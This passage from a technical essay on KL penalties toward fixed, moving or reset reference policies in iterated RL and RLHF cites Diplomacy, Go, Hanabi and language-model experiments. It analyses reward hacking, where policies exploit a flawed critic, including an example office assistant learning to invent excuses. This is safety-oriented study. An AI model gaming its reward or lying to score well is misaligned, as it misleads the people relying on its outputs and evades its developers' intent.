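|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 | 53.7% |
| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 | 41.7% |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 | 35.2% |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 | 25.0% |

Splitting made the score less sensitive to the choice of T, but the choice still mattered, because the four-step chain also lost about half its score when the budget became very large. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the ranges after seeing the results, which favours the longer chains in the middle column. It is fairer to choose each method's best T on two of the robots and test it on the third. The four-step chain then averaged 78.4 and the single step 74.8, with the four-step chain scoring 17.1 points higher on one robot and 8.9 lower on another.

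Taking more steps sometimes made performance much worse. In a version with randomised policies and a different critic, one step performed well on two of the expert datasets at T = 1.5, but performance collapsed when more steps were taken.

The four-step chain trains more policies than the single step and also moves the reference each time. To separate these two effects, Choi and colleagues ran a control in which the second, third and fourth policies all used the first as their reference. Moving the reference changed the average score by −0.73 points, with an uncertainty interval from −10.6 to 8.1. The effect varied widely between tasks, from a gain of 24.9 points with a middling hopping robot to a loss of 32.8 with an expert running robot. In a closer look at two runs on the expert data, with T at 7 and 10, both versions did badly at the second policy, but the fixed-reference version then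 recovered while the moving-reference version kept getting worse.

The benefit of splitting in these experiments therefore can't come from the moving reference alone. The chain's first policy already showed most of the gain at moderately large budgets, and it stayed closer to the recorded actions than the single-step policy did. The final policy, which a developer would deploy, was typically 1.37 times as far from those actions as the first.

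## What changes when every round is tied to the original human policy?

With a moving reference, each round pays only for its distance from the previous policy. A fixed reference charges every new policy for its whole distance from π0, so no round begins with a fresh allowance. If the critic stays fixed as well, the second round solves the same problem as the first and returns the same policy:

π2 ∝ π0 · exp(Q/β) ∝ π1

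The total tilt stays at 1/β however many rounds the loop runs. At β = 1, the probability of the exploit rises from the human's 1% to 2.7% in the first round and stays there.

If the developer re-estimates the critic, later rounds can still change the policy, but not indefinitely. The table compares the two references at β = 1 on the exploit and the stop-or-climb task.

| Round | Exploit, moving reference | Exploit, fixed reference | Climbing, moving reference | Climbing, fixed reference |
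|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 2.7% | 73% | 39% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.7% | 99% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 2.7% | over 99.9% | 39% |

Climbing becomes more common in the second round because the critic now evaluates a policy that usually finishes once it reaches B. With a fixed reference, the rate of climbing settles at 39%. The fixed reference reduces the harm from a bad critic but doesn't remove it. If finishing really loses 10, the settled policy still finishes on 37% of attempts and loses about 3.1 on average. With the moving reference, the loss is nearly 10, while the human gained 0.80.

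The choice of reference also determines how long a critic's mistake lasts. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each improvement step tilts π0 by the current reward estimate, so earlier estimates affect the policy only through the data they helped collect. With a moving reference, the exponent contains the sum of all the critics' scores so far. Suppose the first critic overrates the exploit by 1 unit and every later critic scores it the same as the other actions. The exploit's probability then stays at 2.7% with a moving reference but returns to 1% with a fixed one.

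### Counting the penalty inside the values

The 39% in the table depends on how the developer computes the critic. At the end point, the policy finishes in B 94% of the time, which is 1.96 nats from what the human does there. The critic subtracts that penalty from the value of B, which falls from 4.71 to 2.76. If the developer applied the penalty only when choosing each action and left it out of the values, climbing would score 4.71 and the loop would settle at 82% climbing. That policy does worse on the loop's intended objective, which is total reward minus all the penalties along the way. It scores 1.00, compared with 1.39 for the policy that climbs 39% of the time and 0.95 for the human.

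Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the general theory. They define the value of a policy as if the penalty were a cost that the environment charged at every step:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ γ^t ( R_t − β · KL_t ) ]

Here KL_t is the divergence of π from the reference in the state reached at step t. They prove that the usual machinery of dynamic programming still works with this definition. One step of evaluation or improvement shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates of the values to at most γ times its previous size. There is therefore exactly one penalised optimum, and policy iteration with penalised values converges to it from any starting point. For a KL penalty toward π0, the optimum satisfies

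V(s) = β · log Σ π0(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This replaces the Bellman optimality equation, V(s) = max Q(s, a). The maximum is now a soft one, weighted by the human's probabilities, so the human policy appears in the equation that defines the end point. In Howard's version, the human policy only determined where the loop began.

Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, derived a similar equation for tasks that measure success by average reward. They also warn about algorithms that penalise the step but evaluate policies without the penalty. Their example is A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a bonus for randomness. Its objective changes from round to round, and they believe it need not converge. In their small test, however, a method with this flaw performed about as well as a corrected version.

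Developers of language models commonly put the penalty in the right place by subtracting it from the reward at each word. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that, without discounting, the expected per-word penalties add up to the KL divergence for the whole answer.

### Proximal steps and Tikhonov regularization

The same contrast exists in ordinary optimization. Choi and colleagues give a two-coordinate example that starts at (1, 1) and has its optimum at (0, 0). With a moving reference, ten steps of size 1 bring both coordinates below 0.001. If the reference stays at (1, 1), every step leads to (1/2, 1/3).

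Optimization theorists call the first procedure a proximal-point method and the second Tikhonov regularization. Both add a penalty to the same objective. In the proximal-point method, the penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, because the policy's distance from its predecessor is then zero. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021) use this fact in *Geometric Value Iteration*, in a proof about penalties toward the previous policy. With the penalty gone, nothing keeps the solution away from the critic's optimum. In Tikhonov regularization the penalty remains, so the solution is a compromise between the objective and the starting point.

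Neu and colleagues show that an exact version of TRPO belongs to the proximal family and converges to the optimal policy. This is a stronger result than Schulman and colleagues' proof that the policy never gets worse, and from a safety perspective it is less reassuring. Geist and colleagues bound the speed of such methods. With exact calculations, the average shortfall over K rounds is at most

( 2γG + D ) / ( (1 − γ)² · K )

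where G is the largest initial gap in value and D is β times the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. If the human takes the rarest action one time in a million, D is 13.8β. The human's habits therefore affect how long the loop might take, but their contribution shrinks to zero as K grows.

Fixing the reference isn't enough to keep the policy close to it if the developer weakens the penalty over time. Neu and colleagues discuss a scheme called dual averaging, which keeps the same reference but typically lowers the penalty each round. If the critic is fixed and the penalty strength in round k is β/k, round k produces π0 · exp(kQ/β), the same policy that a moving reference reaches after k rounds at strength β. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, suggest gradually lowering the penalty to solve the original, unpenalised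 problem.

Most of this literature treats falling short of the unpenalised optimum as a defect. In one of Neu and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid had to pass up a reward of 50 to reach one of 200. The method that fixed both the reference and the penalty strength never found the best route at any strength they chose, and they call fixing both a bad choice. But their reference policy moved at random, so the agent had no reason to stay close to it. A developer who trusts the human more than the critic wants the loop to stop short of the unpenalised optimum.

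### How much more likely can an action become?

With a fixed reference, the total tilt stays at 1/β, and a finite total tilt limits how much more likely any action can become. The limit follows from dividing the new policy by the human's:

π(a | s) / π0(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(Q/β) over the human's actions. Suppose the scores in a state span a range R. Then Z(s) is at least exp(Q_min/β), so the ratio is at most

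exp( R / β )

With a fixed reference, this limit applies to the final policy, whereas with a moving reference it applies to each round and the factors multiply. A fixed reference also keeps every action at least exp(−R/β) times as likely as it was under the human policy. For the office assistant, R is 3, so the limit at β = 1 is a factor of 20. The invented excuse becomes only 8.6 times as likely, because its growth depends on how far it scores above the human's usual replies, not above the worst one.

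The bound has the same form as the quantilizer's, with exp(R/β) in place of 1/q. If the human does something catastrophic with probability c in a given situation, the new policy does it with probability at most c · exp(R/β). This holds even if the critic ranks the catastrophic action first and makes different mistakes in every round, as long as its scores stay within the range, which a developer can enforce by clipping them.

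Performance still depends on the critic's accuracy. Zhan and colleagues prove that if the critic's penalised values are wrong by up to ε in every round, the loop can end with action values up to 2γε/(1 − γ)² below the penalised optimum. This is the same multiplier that Scherrer and Lesner give for ordinary policy iteration, so although a fixed reference limits how far evaluation errors can move the policy, it doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee against them.

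A long task can make the bound useless. When γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, action values can span up to 100 units, so β would have to be about 43 to guarantee that no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Including the penalty in the values doesn't widen that range, because the penalised values start at those of the human policy, which are at least 0, and Zhan and colleagues prove that exact rounds never lower them. The bound also covers only one decision at a time, and the factors for successive decisions can multiply over a long episode.

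### What the bound costs

The penalty holds back a good action as firmly as a bad one. If the action that the human takes 1% of the time were really a better reply that people seldom think of, a fixed reference at β = 1 would keep it at 2.7% too. Geist and colleagues bound the loss. The penalised optimum falls short of the true one by at most the difference between the largest and smallest possible penalty, divided by 1 − γ. For a KL penalty toward π0, this comes to

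β · log(1/p) / (1 − γ)

where p is the probability of the human's rarest action in any state. The table applies different penalty strengths to a single decision, in which the rare action really is better by 1 unit.

| β | Largest possible increase in any action's probability | Share of the 1% action | Score lost compared with always taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 times | 1.6% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 0.97 |
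| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 6.9% | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 148 times | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 99.6% | 0.004 |

Geist and colleagues' formula bounds the loss at 4.6 for β = 1 and 0.46 for β = 0.1, far above the actual losses here. But no row has both a small loss and a small increase. By the compounding law, the shares for β = 1, 0.2 and 0.1 match those a moving reference reaches after one, five and ten rounds at β = 1.

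As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the critic's optimum among the actions the human sometimes takes. If the scores have no upper limit, that optimum may not exist. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the original distribution has several clusters and the reward is how far to the right a point lies. A moderate penalty shifts the clusters to the right and keeps their shape recognisable. A bell-shaped cluster shifts by its variance divided by β, so as the penalty shrinks, the whole distribution moves right without limit. No finite R exists in this example, so the exp(R/β) bound doesn't apply at any penalty strength.

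### Pulling toward the human and the latest policy together

Many training methods use both kinds of reference. In the usual form of PPO for language models, a KL penalty discourages distance from π0 and a separate clipping rule limits each update's departure from the latest policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these two limits increasingly conflict. As the latest policy π_t moves away from π0, fewer policies are close to both. They replace the two mechanisms with a single penalty,

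β · [ α · KL(π ‖ π0) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_t) ]

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the pull is toward the human. This is equivalent to using one mixed reference, and the best policy is

π_t+1 ∝ π0^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(Q/β)

With a fixed critic, each round keeps a fraction 1 − α of the tilt so far and adds 1/β. The total tilt after K rounds is therefore

[ 1 − (1 − α)^K ] / (αβ)

which approaches 1/(αβ). Any constant pull toward π0, however weak, gives a finite limit, and no action can become more than exp(R/(αβ)) times as likely as it was under the human policy. At β = 1, the exploit levels off at 6.9% if α = 0.5. If α = 0.1, it levels off at 99.6%, so the limit is of little use.

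The limit is the same as for a purely fixed reference with penalty strength αβ, because the part of the penalty that refers to the latest policy vanishes once the policy stops changing, leaving only α · β · KL(π ‖ π0). Zhan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for tasks with many steps and a re-estimated critic. With exact penalised values, the loop converges to the same penalised optimum, and the strength of the pull toward the latest policy affects only the speed. In our notation, the guaranteed bound on the error is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − γ) each round, so α = 0.1 may require about ten times as many rounds as α = 1. Brown and colleagues' method for language models has the same structure, although they set the pull toward the latest policy to zero in their experiments.

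He and colleagues distil each round by fine-tuning the model on its own answers. Each answer has a weight, which is the product of exp(A/β), where A is its score relative to the average, and

( π0(y) / π_t(y) )^α

The second factor reduces the weight of answers that have become more likely than they were under π0. An answer that is now 100 times as likely keeps 63% of its weight if α = 0.1 and 10% if α = 0.5.

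They wanted to let the model move further from the original, toward high-scoring answers that the original rarely produces. Lowering α improved performance and lengthened answers. At α = 0 the model began to exploit the reward, writing needlessly long answers, 8% of which lacked the marker that ends an answer. They tested values of α around 0.1 and of β around 0.05. At those central values, the limit on the total tilt is 200. The method rescales the scores in each batch to a standard deviation of 1, so an answer that stayed one standard deviation above the rest could in principle become exp(200) times as likely. The length of training and a cap on the weights presumably keep the model far below that limit.

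How the developer mixes the policies also matters. The formula above averages the logarithms of their probabilities. If the reference were a plain average of the probabilities, half from π0 and half from the latest policy, the exploit would level off at 44% instead of 6.9%.

### References that lose touch with the human

A running average of recent policies resembles a mixed reference, since it begins at π0 and changes slowly. But the weight on π0 shrinks every round instead of staying at α. Suppose the reference moves 2% of the way toward the latest policy after each round, averaging logarithms. The reference's own tilt then grows by 0.02/β per round and never levels off. If the reference is instead an equal average of every policy so far, including π0, the total tilt after K rounds is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/β, which also grows without limit even though each round adds less.

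| Reference at β = 1 | Limit of the total tilt | Exploit after 10 rounds | Round in which the exploit passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1 | 2.7% | Never |
| 50% π0, 50% latest policy | 2 | 6.9% | Never |
| 10% π0, 90% latest policy | 10 | 87% | 6 |
| Equal average of all policies so far | None | 16% | 56 |
| Running average, moving 2% per round | None | 3.2% | 181 |
| Latest policy | None | 99.6% | 5 |

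After ten rounds, the running average looks almost as safe as a fixed reference and far safer than a 10% pull toward π0, so a short test would rank these references misleadingly. J-BOND's anchor is similar, but it averages the network's weights rather than its log-probabilities, so these figures only approximate its behaviour.

A reference can also permanently limit the policy without keeping it near the human. In *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026) study controllers for systems that respond linearly to their inputs, such as simple models of machines. Their controller has to learn how the system behaves while running it, which requires some random variation in the inputs. This randomness dies out when the reference is the latest policy and the penalty is constant. To prevent this, Bhole and colleagues temper the reference, which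 means they raise the latest policy's probabilities to a power below 1 and rescale them.

Tempering a bell-shaped distribution makes it wider without moving its centre, so it preserves some randomness but doesn't pull the controller back toward its original behaviour. Bhole and colleagues prove that when the system is known, the controller's average response still converges to the unpenalised optimum, while its randomness stays above a minimum proportional to the penalty strength.

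Suppose there are only two actions, one of which is the exploit, with β = 1 and a power of 0.5. Under tempering, the total tilt approaches 2, as it does with a half-and-half mixture of π0 and the latest policy. But tempering also halves the log of the original odds each round, until the human's reluctance to use the exploit has no effect. The exploit levels off at 88%, compared with 6.9% for the mixture. Tempering in effect pulls toward a policy that chooses at random, which would use the exploit half the time.

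### Moving the weights back toward the starting model

A developer can also let a round run without any penalty toward π0 and then move the network's weights part of the way back to those of the original model. If each round shifts the weights by the same amount u in the same direction and the developer then removes a fraction λ of the total change, the distance from the original approaches

u · (1 − λ) / λ

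This limit is u for λ = 50% and 9u for λ = 10%. It exists only if the developer always goes back toward the original weights. Going back toward the weights from the start of the current round only shortens each step to (1 − λ)u, and the total keeps growing.

For a policy whose weights are the log-probabilities of its actions, interpolating the weights works like a mixed reference. With steps at β = 1, the total tilt approaches 1 if λ = 50%, which holds the exploit at 2.7%, and 9 if λ = 10%, which lets it reach 98.8%. No such formula exists for a large neural network, because its behaviour isn't a linear function of its weights, and a small change in the weights can change the behaviour a lot. Interpolation can therefore bound the weights without giving a limit like exp(R/β) on individual actions, so the developer has to measure the resulting policy's distance from π0 separately.

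## What happened when the reference policy was kept, moved or dropped in practice?

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, is the best-known case of repeated improvement with no reference policy. DeepMind had trained its predecessors' networks to predict human experts' moves, then refined them with reinforcement learning and combined them with a tree search. One of those predecessors, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

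AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its training as policy iteration. The loop is the same as in expert iteration for Hex. A tree search of 1,600 simulations per move improves the policy, and the winner of each self-play game provides the evaluation.

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. A larger version, which trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used much the same algorithm but also learned from human games and used hand-designed input features. Since the two programs differed in more than their starting point, we can't tell from the match how much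 of the gap came from the human data.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. The imitator remained better at predicting professionals' moves. The self-taught player rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use. About 47 hours into training it favoured one common in professional games, and later it switched to a previously unknown variation. It didn't learn to read "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners meet early on, until late in training.

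This drift did no harm in Go, because the rules determine who has won, so the final score can't be wrong. It also didn't matter that opponents found the moves strange.

### Diplomacy with and without a human reference

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's units as well as its own side's. Only one player can win outright, but winning without cooperating is very hard. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

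DORA, an early Diplomacy program, learned the game from random play without human data, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with other players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that DORA's preferred order for a unit matched the human's only 29.1% of the time.

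piKL adds a KL penalty toward a network that imitates human players. It applies the penalty while searching for the next move, so there are no training rounds. It was tested in Diplomacy at several penalty strengths, β. At β = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as plain imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At β = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and was about 6% better at predicting people. In the long run, the policy's KL divergence from the human one is provably at most D/β, where D is the largest possible reward. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. The measured accuracy is much stronger evidence of human-like play than this theorem is.

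In chess and Go, a moderate amount of search made the programs more human-like than imitation alone. A chess network that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3% when the pull toward the network was moderate, but lowered it to 52.4% when the pull was weakest. The corresponding figures for Go were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. With some settings, the program with search won more than 90% of games against the plain imitation network and still predicted people's moves better. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan ahead, which a network without search imitates badly. The learned π0 was therefore a flawed copy of its demonstrators, and a small improvement step brought it closer to them.

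Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then applied the penalty in every round of training. Their program, Diplodocus, follows DORA's training loop closely, but its search penalises departures from the human imitation policy. This reference policy stays fixed while the critic keeps learning.

Each simulated player draws its penalty strength at random, to represent people of different styles. In training, the strengths were 0.01 and 0.1 for one version, Diplodocus-High, and 0.0001 and 0.1 for the other, Diplodocus-Low. In real games, both versions model the other players as drawn from such a mixture, but after the first turn they choose their own moves at β = 0.0001. At that strength, each nat of departure from the human policy is penalized as much as losing a hundredth of a percentage point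 of the score. The penalty therefore has little direct effect on the finished program's moves. It mainly affects the simulated players that the program trained with and the values it learned from them.

The researchers tested the programs against a varied pool of other programs, then in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Four programs played 50 games each. Each game had one program and six anonymous humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid participants by the hour to discourage collusion. An average player would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

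| Program | Tie to human play during training | Score against programs | Score against humans | Tournament rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty in every round | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty in every round, weaker for some players | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| DNVI-NPU | Human starting point, with new policies kept out of self-play | 20% | – | – |
| BRBot | No penalty, but all opponents imitate humans | 18% | 23% | 6 |
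| DNVI | Human starting point only | 15% | – | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games. The programs' tournament scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 points, so the results don't show a difference between Diplodocus and the best humans, or a clear one between Diplodocus and BRBot. A contractor also ended too many of the first 80 or so games early. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and each chose one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

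DNVI is the most useful comparison for a developer who hopes that a human starting point will be enough, because it began with a policy and values learned from people and nothing kept it close to them. As training went on, DNVI and DORA got worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and kept predicting them accurately. We would expect this from the theory of a fixed reference. But BRBot had no penalty on its own moves and still did fairly well with people, so much of the benefit in this game seems to come from training among human-like players, whether or not the program has to act like one.

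The accuracy figures measure how often a policy's most probable order is the one a human gave. A policy could score very well and still, once in a thousand turns, do something no person would.

### Why do human conventions matter in one game and not the other?

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, an optimal strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, however unusual. Self-play can in principle find such a strategy without any information about people.

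No such guarantee exists where players need to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that any number of conventions may work, that humans use only a few of them, and that a program could not work out which ones even with unlimited computing power. In their clearest example, programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to follow the local custom at a four-way stop even if its own solution is just as good.

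In games of this kind, the demonstrator can also determine where policy iteration ends. The earlier result that the starting policy doesn't affect the end point applies to a single decision-maker in a fixed environment, where the Bellman optimality equation has only one solution. When two cars meet on a narrow road, each driver must choose a side. If the loop starts from drivers who keep right 90% of the time, greedy improvement leads to always keeping right. If it starts from drivers who choose at random, it may settle on the left just as easily as on the right. Either way, neither driver can then do better by switching sides alone. But DNVI's drift suggests that in a large game, starting with human conventions isn't a dependable way to keep them.

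### A fixed reference in Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the pair uses a limited supply of hints to earn up to 25 points. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a Hanabi program that alternates between search and distillation, with each new network estimating values for the next search. They made the search always penalise distance from the first imitation of human players, to stop the policy from drifting away from human conventions.

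They ran only one round of this loop, because it was enough for their purposes. Generating the games took 500 GPUs 42 hours. The round raised the policy's self-play score from 19.7 to between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on the penalty, and the weakest penalty gave the highest score. Because there was only one round, we can learn little from the experiment about how well a fixed reference works over many rounds.

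The paper offers some evidence about what happens without a reference policy. The researchers trained their final program to partner the improved human model, with a small penalty for departing from human play. For comparison, they trained a second program, without the penalty, to partner the plain imitation of humans. The second program averaged 23.2 points with its simulated partner but 21.2 with real experts, with whom it reached a perfect score in 23% of games. The penalised program averaged 22.2 points with experts and reached a perfect score in 32% of games. Differences that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time for the average and 6% for perfect games. With 56 players of mixed skill, the two programs did about equally well.

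Hu and colleagues suspect that the unpenalised program had overfitted to flaws in the simulated human. The simulated human is in effect part of the critic, because its responses determine which of the program's actions earn points. A program can therefore exploit it as it might exploit a reward model.

### Starting each round from the human, the latest policy or a point in between

Games give a reliable final score, but developers of language models usually have to train their critic on human preferences. Wolf and colleagues, whose four-round experiment showed the advantage of restarting from the original policy, also tried starting a round from a policy between those at the start and end of the previous round. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each round, this reward model compared pairs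 of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a new, 70-million-parameter reward model on the comparisons.

| Start of each round | Reference for the KL penalty | Outcome over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | The same policy | Better each round, and the best overall |
| Partway between the last round's start and end | That starting point | Steady gains on average, but the worst runs did not recover |
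| Latest policy | Latest policy | Overoptimized again in round two and did not recover |

The policies that started from the latest version learned from reward models trained on a fixed-size sample of past comparisons. The fair comparison is with restarted runs that used the same kind of sample, and those runs improved in every round.

According to Wolf and colleagues, the policy fails to recover because long optimization has left it giving much the same answers every time. The new critic then has few alternatives to reinforce, even if it now gives the old answers low scores. This fits the earlier result that the average score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current policy, which is close to zero when every answer is alike.

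Interpolation moves the policy back only toward the start of the previous round, which has itself moved away from the original human policy. Each step is therefore shorter, but the total distance from that policy keeps growing. The interpolated runs began their later rounds at a large KL divergence from the original policy, as did the runs that continued without interpolation.

The KL penalty had very little effect in this experiment. Its strength was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost only 0.02 points of reward. The restart itself and the limit of 6,000 training steps presumably held back the restarted runs, though they could still move a long way within a round. By the fourth round, the critic had improved, so restarted policies kept positive true scores even beyond about 200 nats, where the first round's policies had collapsed.

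The reward model's training data made a large difference. Training on the comparisons from every round worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, although it takes more compute with each round. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave smaller gains. Averaging the reward models from several rounds did no better than using the newest one, at least at the smallest size, but with 160-million-parameter reward models it came close to training on all the comparisons. The interpolated runs also improved substantially at that size, and Wolf and colleagues think interpolation might match restarting if it had more rounds.

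They measured success as an average over 2,000 held-out instructions. A harmful answer that appears once in a million responses would have about a 0.2% chance of turning up in such a test. The average also obscured some more common problems. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distribution of the critic's scores with the judge's, the two differed at large KL divergences in every round.

### When resetting the reference helped

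Ackermann and colleagues got large gains from the opposite approach. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, and again used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained a smaller reward model once on its labels, froze it, and then trained the policies against it using GRPO with a KL penalty. In their new version, they replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps, which they call a reference reset.

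The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter judge preferred each policy's summaries to the dataset's reference summaries. Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are families of openly available language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and trust-region DPO also resets the reference policy.

| Model | Imitation only | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
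|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models but did nothing for the largest Qwen model. The smallest Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them. Resets made little difference to DPO, perhaps because it has no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference, the 1.5-billion one 27.1% and 27.6%, and the 3-billion one 49.2% and 52.8%.

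These results conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than they seem to. Both groups let the reference move, but Ackermann and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.2 to 0.4 with their resets on the Pythia models, at least 2,000 times the strength Wolf and colleagues used. The reward scales may differ, but each round in the summarization experiment almost certainly changed the policy much less. Training also stopped after a limited number of rounds, so it wouldn't show what many more rounds would have done. The size of the gain varied with the task and model, and neither experiment tested for rare harms.

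### Why didn't a weaker penalty work as well?

By the compounding law, several rounds with a moving reference should end at the same policy as one round with a fixed reference and a weaker penalty. One of the follow-up tests ran for 1,500 steps, or seven and a half rounds of 200. At β = 0.3, they should be equivalent to one round at about β = 0.04. Ackermann and colleagues covered that value when they searched for the best fixed penalty on the small Pythia model, trying strengths from 0.03 to 0.08, but none matched the results of resetting the reference.

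They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round reached its optimum, this schedule would produce the same policy as resetting in every round. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resetting.

The equivalence applies only to the best possible policy under each penalty. Training takes a limited number of steps and may not reach that policy, so two objectives with the same optimum can give different models. The researchers' explanation is that resets guide training through regions where the critic is more accurate.

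In their argument, a policy is on a sharp peak of the critic's score if a small change to its weights makes the score fall steeply, and on a flat one if the score hardly changes. They assume that nearly identical answers are about equally good, so a critic that gives two such answers very different scores must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak is therefore more likely to be scoring well because of an error. They prove a version of this, in which the critic's excess error on pairs of the policy's answers is at least proportional to how often those pairs are nearly identical but scored very differently.

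Measurements from the small Pythia model fit the explanation. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient of the training objective became large. Once the reward had levelled off, further training made the gradient smaller, the peak flatter and the critic's predictions of the judge's preferences more accurate. The next round began from that better region, and the new penalty kept the policy near it. A weaker penalty toward the original model still pulls the policy back toward its starting point. Longer intervals between resets generally worked better, which fits the finding that the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward stalls. The interval was set at 200 steps mainly because longer ones took too much compute.

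Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas a language model chooses among separate words. They also acknowledge that it covers only sharp errors, and a critic can be wrong over a broad, flat region. The office assistant's critic may well be wrong in this way. If it scores any plausible excuse highly, rewording the excuse barely changes the score, so a preference for flat regions would not discourage the assistant from lying. Each reset would also give the lie another chance to spread.

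If flatness is what helps, a developer can aim for it directly, without a reference policy. Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a penalty for large gradients from the reward. On AlpacaFarm it gave the best win rate for all three model sizes, at 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%, with no KL penalty. Across three repetitions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its advantage was clearest when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model.

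### What developers do, and when dropping the penalty is costly

Ackermann and colleagues reviewed published training recipes and found that practice was divided in 2025. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two large language models, were trained without the KL penalty on tasks that a rule can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Developers who drop the penalty do so to let the model move further from where it started. Kimi K2's developers kept the penalty to stabilize training.

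ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs on reasoning problems, introduced the reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues adapted. It resets the reference when the reward stops rising, on the grounds that the penalty has by then come to outweigh the reward. Ackermann and colleagues doubt this explanation because, if it were right, a smaller penalty should have worked as well as resets in their experiments, and it did not. An earlier method, Elastic Reset, periodically replaces the policy with a running average of its own weights, then restarts the average from the original model. Each reset therefore moves the policy part of the way back toward its starting point, which ProRL's resets do not do. Google DeepMind's J-BOND also uses a running average as its reference, but never resets it to the original model.

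The reasons these developers give concern performance and stability, not whether the penalty was also limiting some rare and harmful behaviour.

Experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how much the effect of keeping, moving or dropping the reference policy can depend on the critic. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen models, once with a rule that checked the final answer and once with another language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct solution and rated each attempt from 1 to 5. Both versions also rewarded the right format. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

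| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
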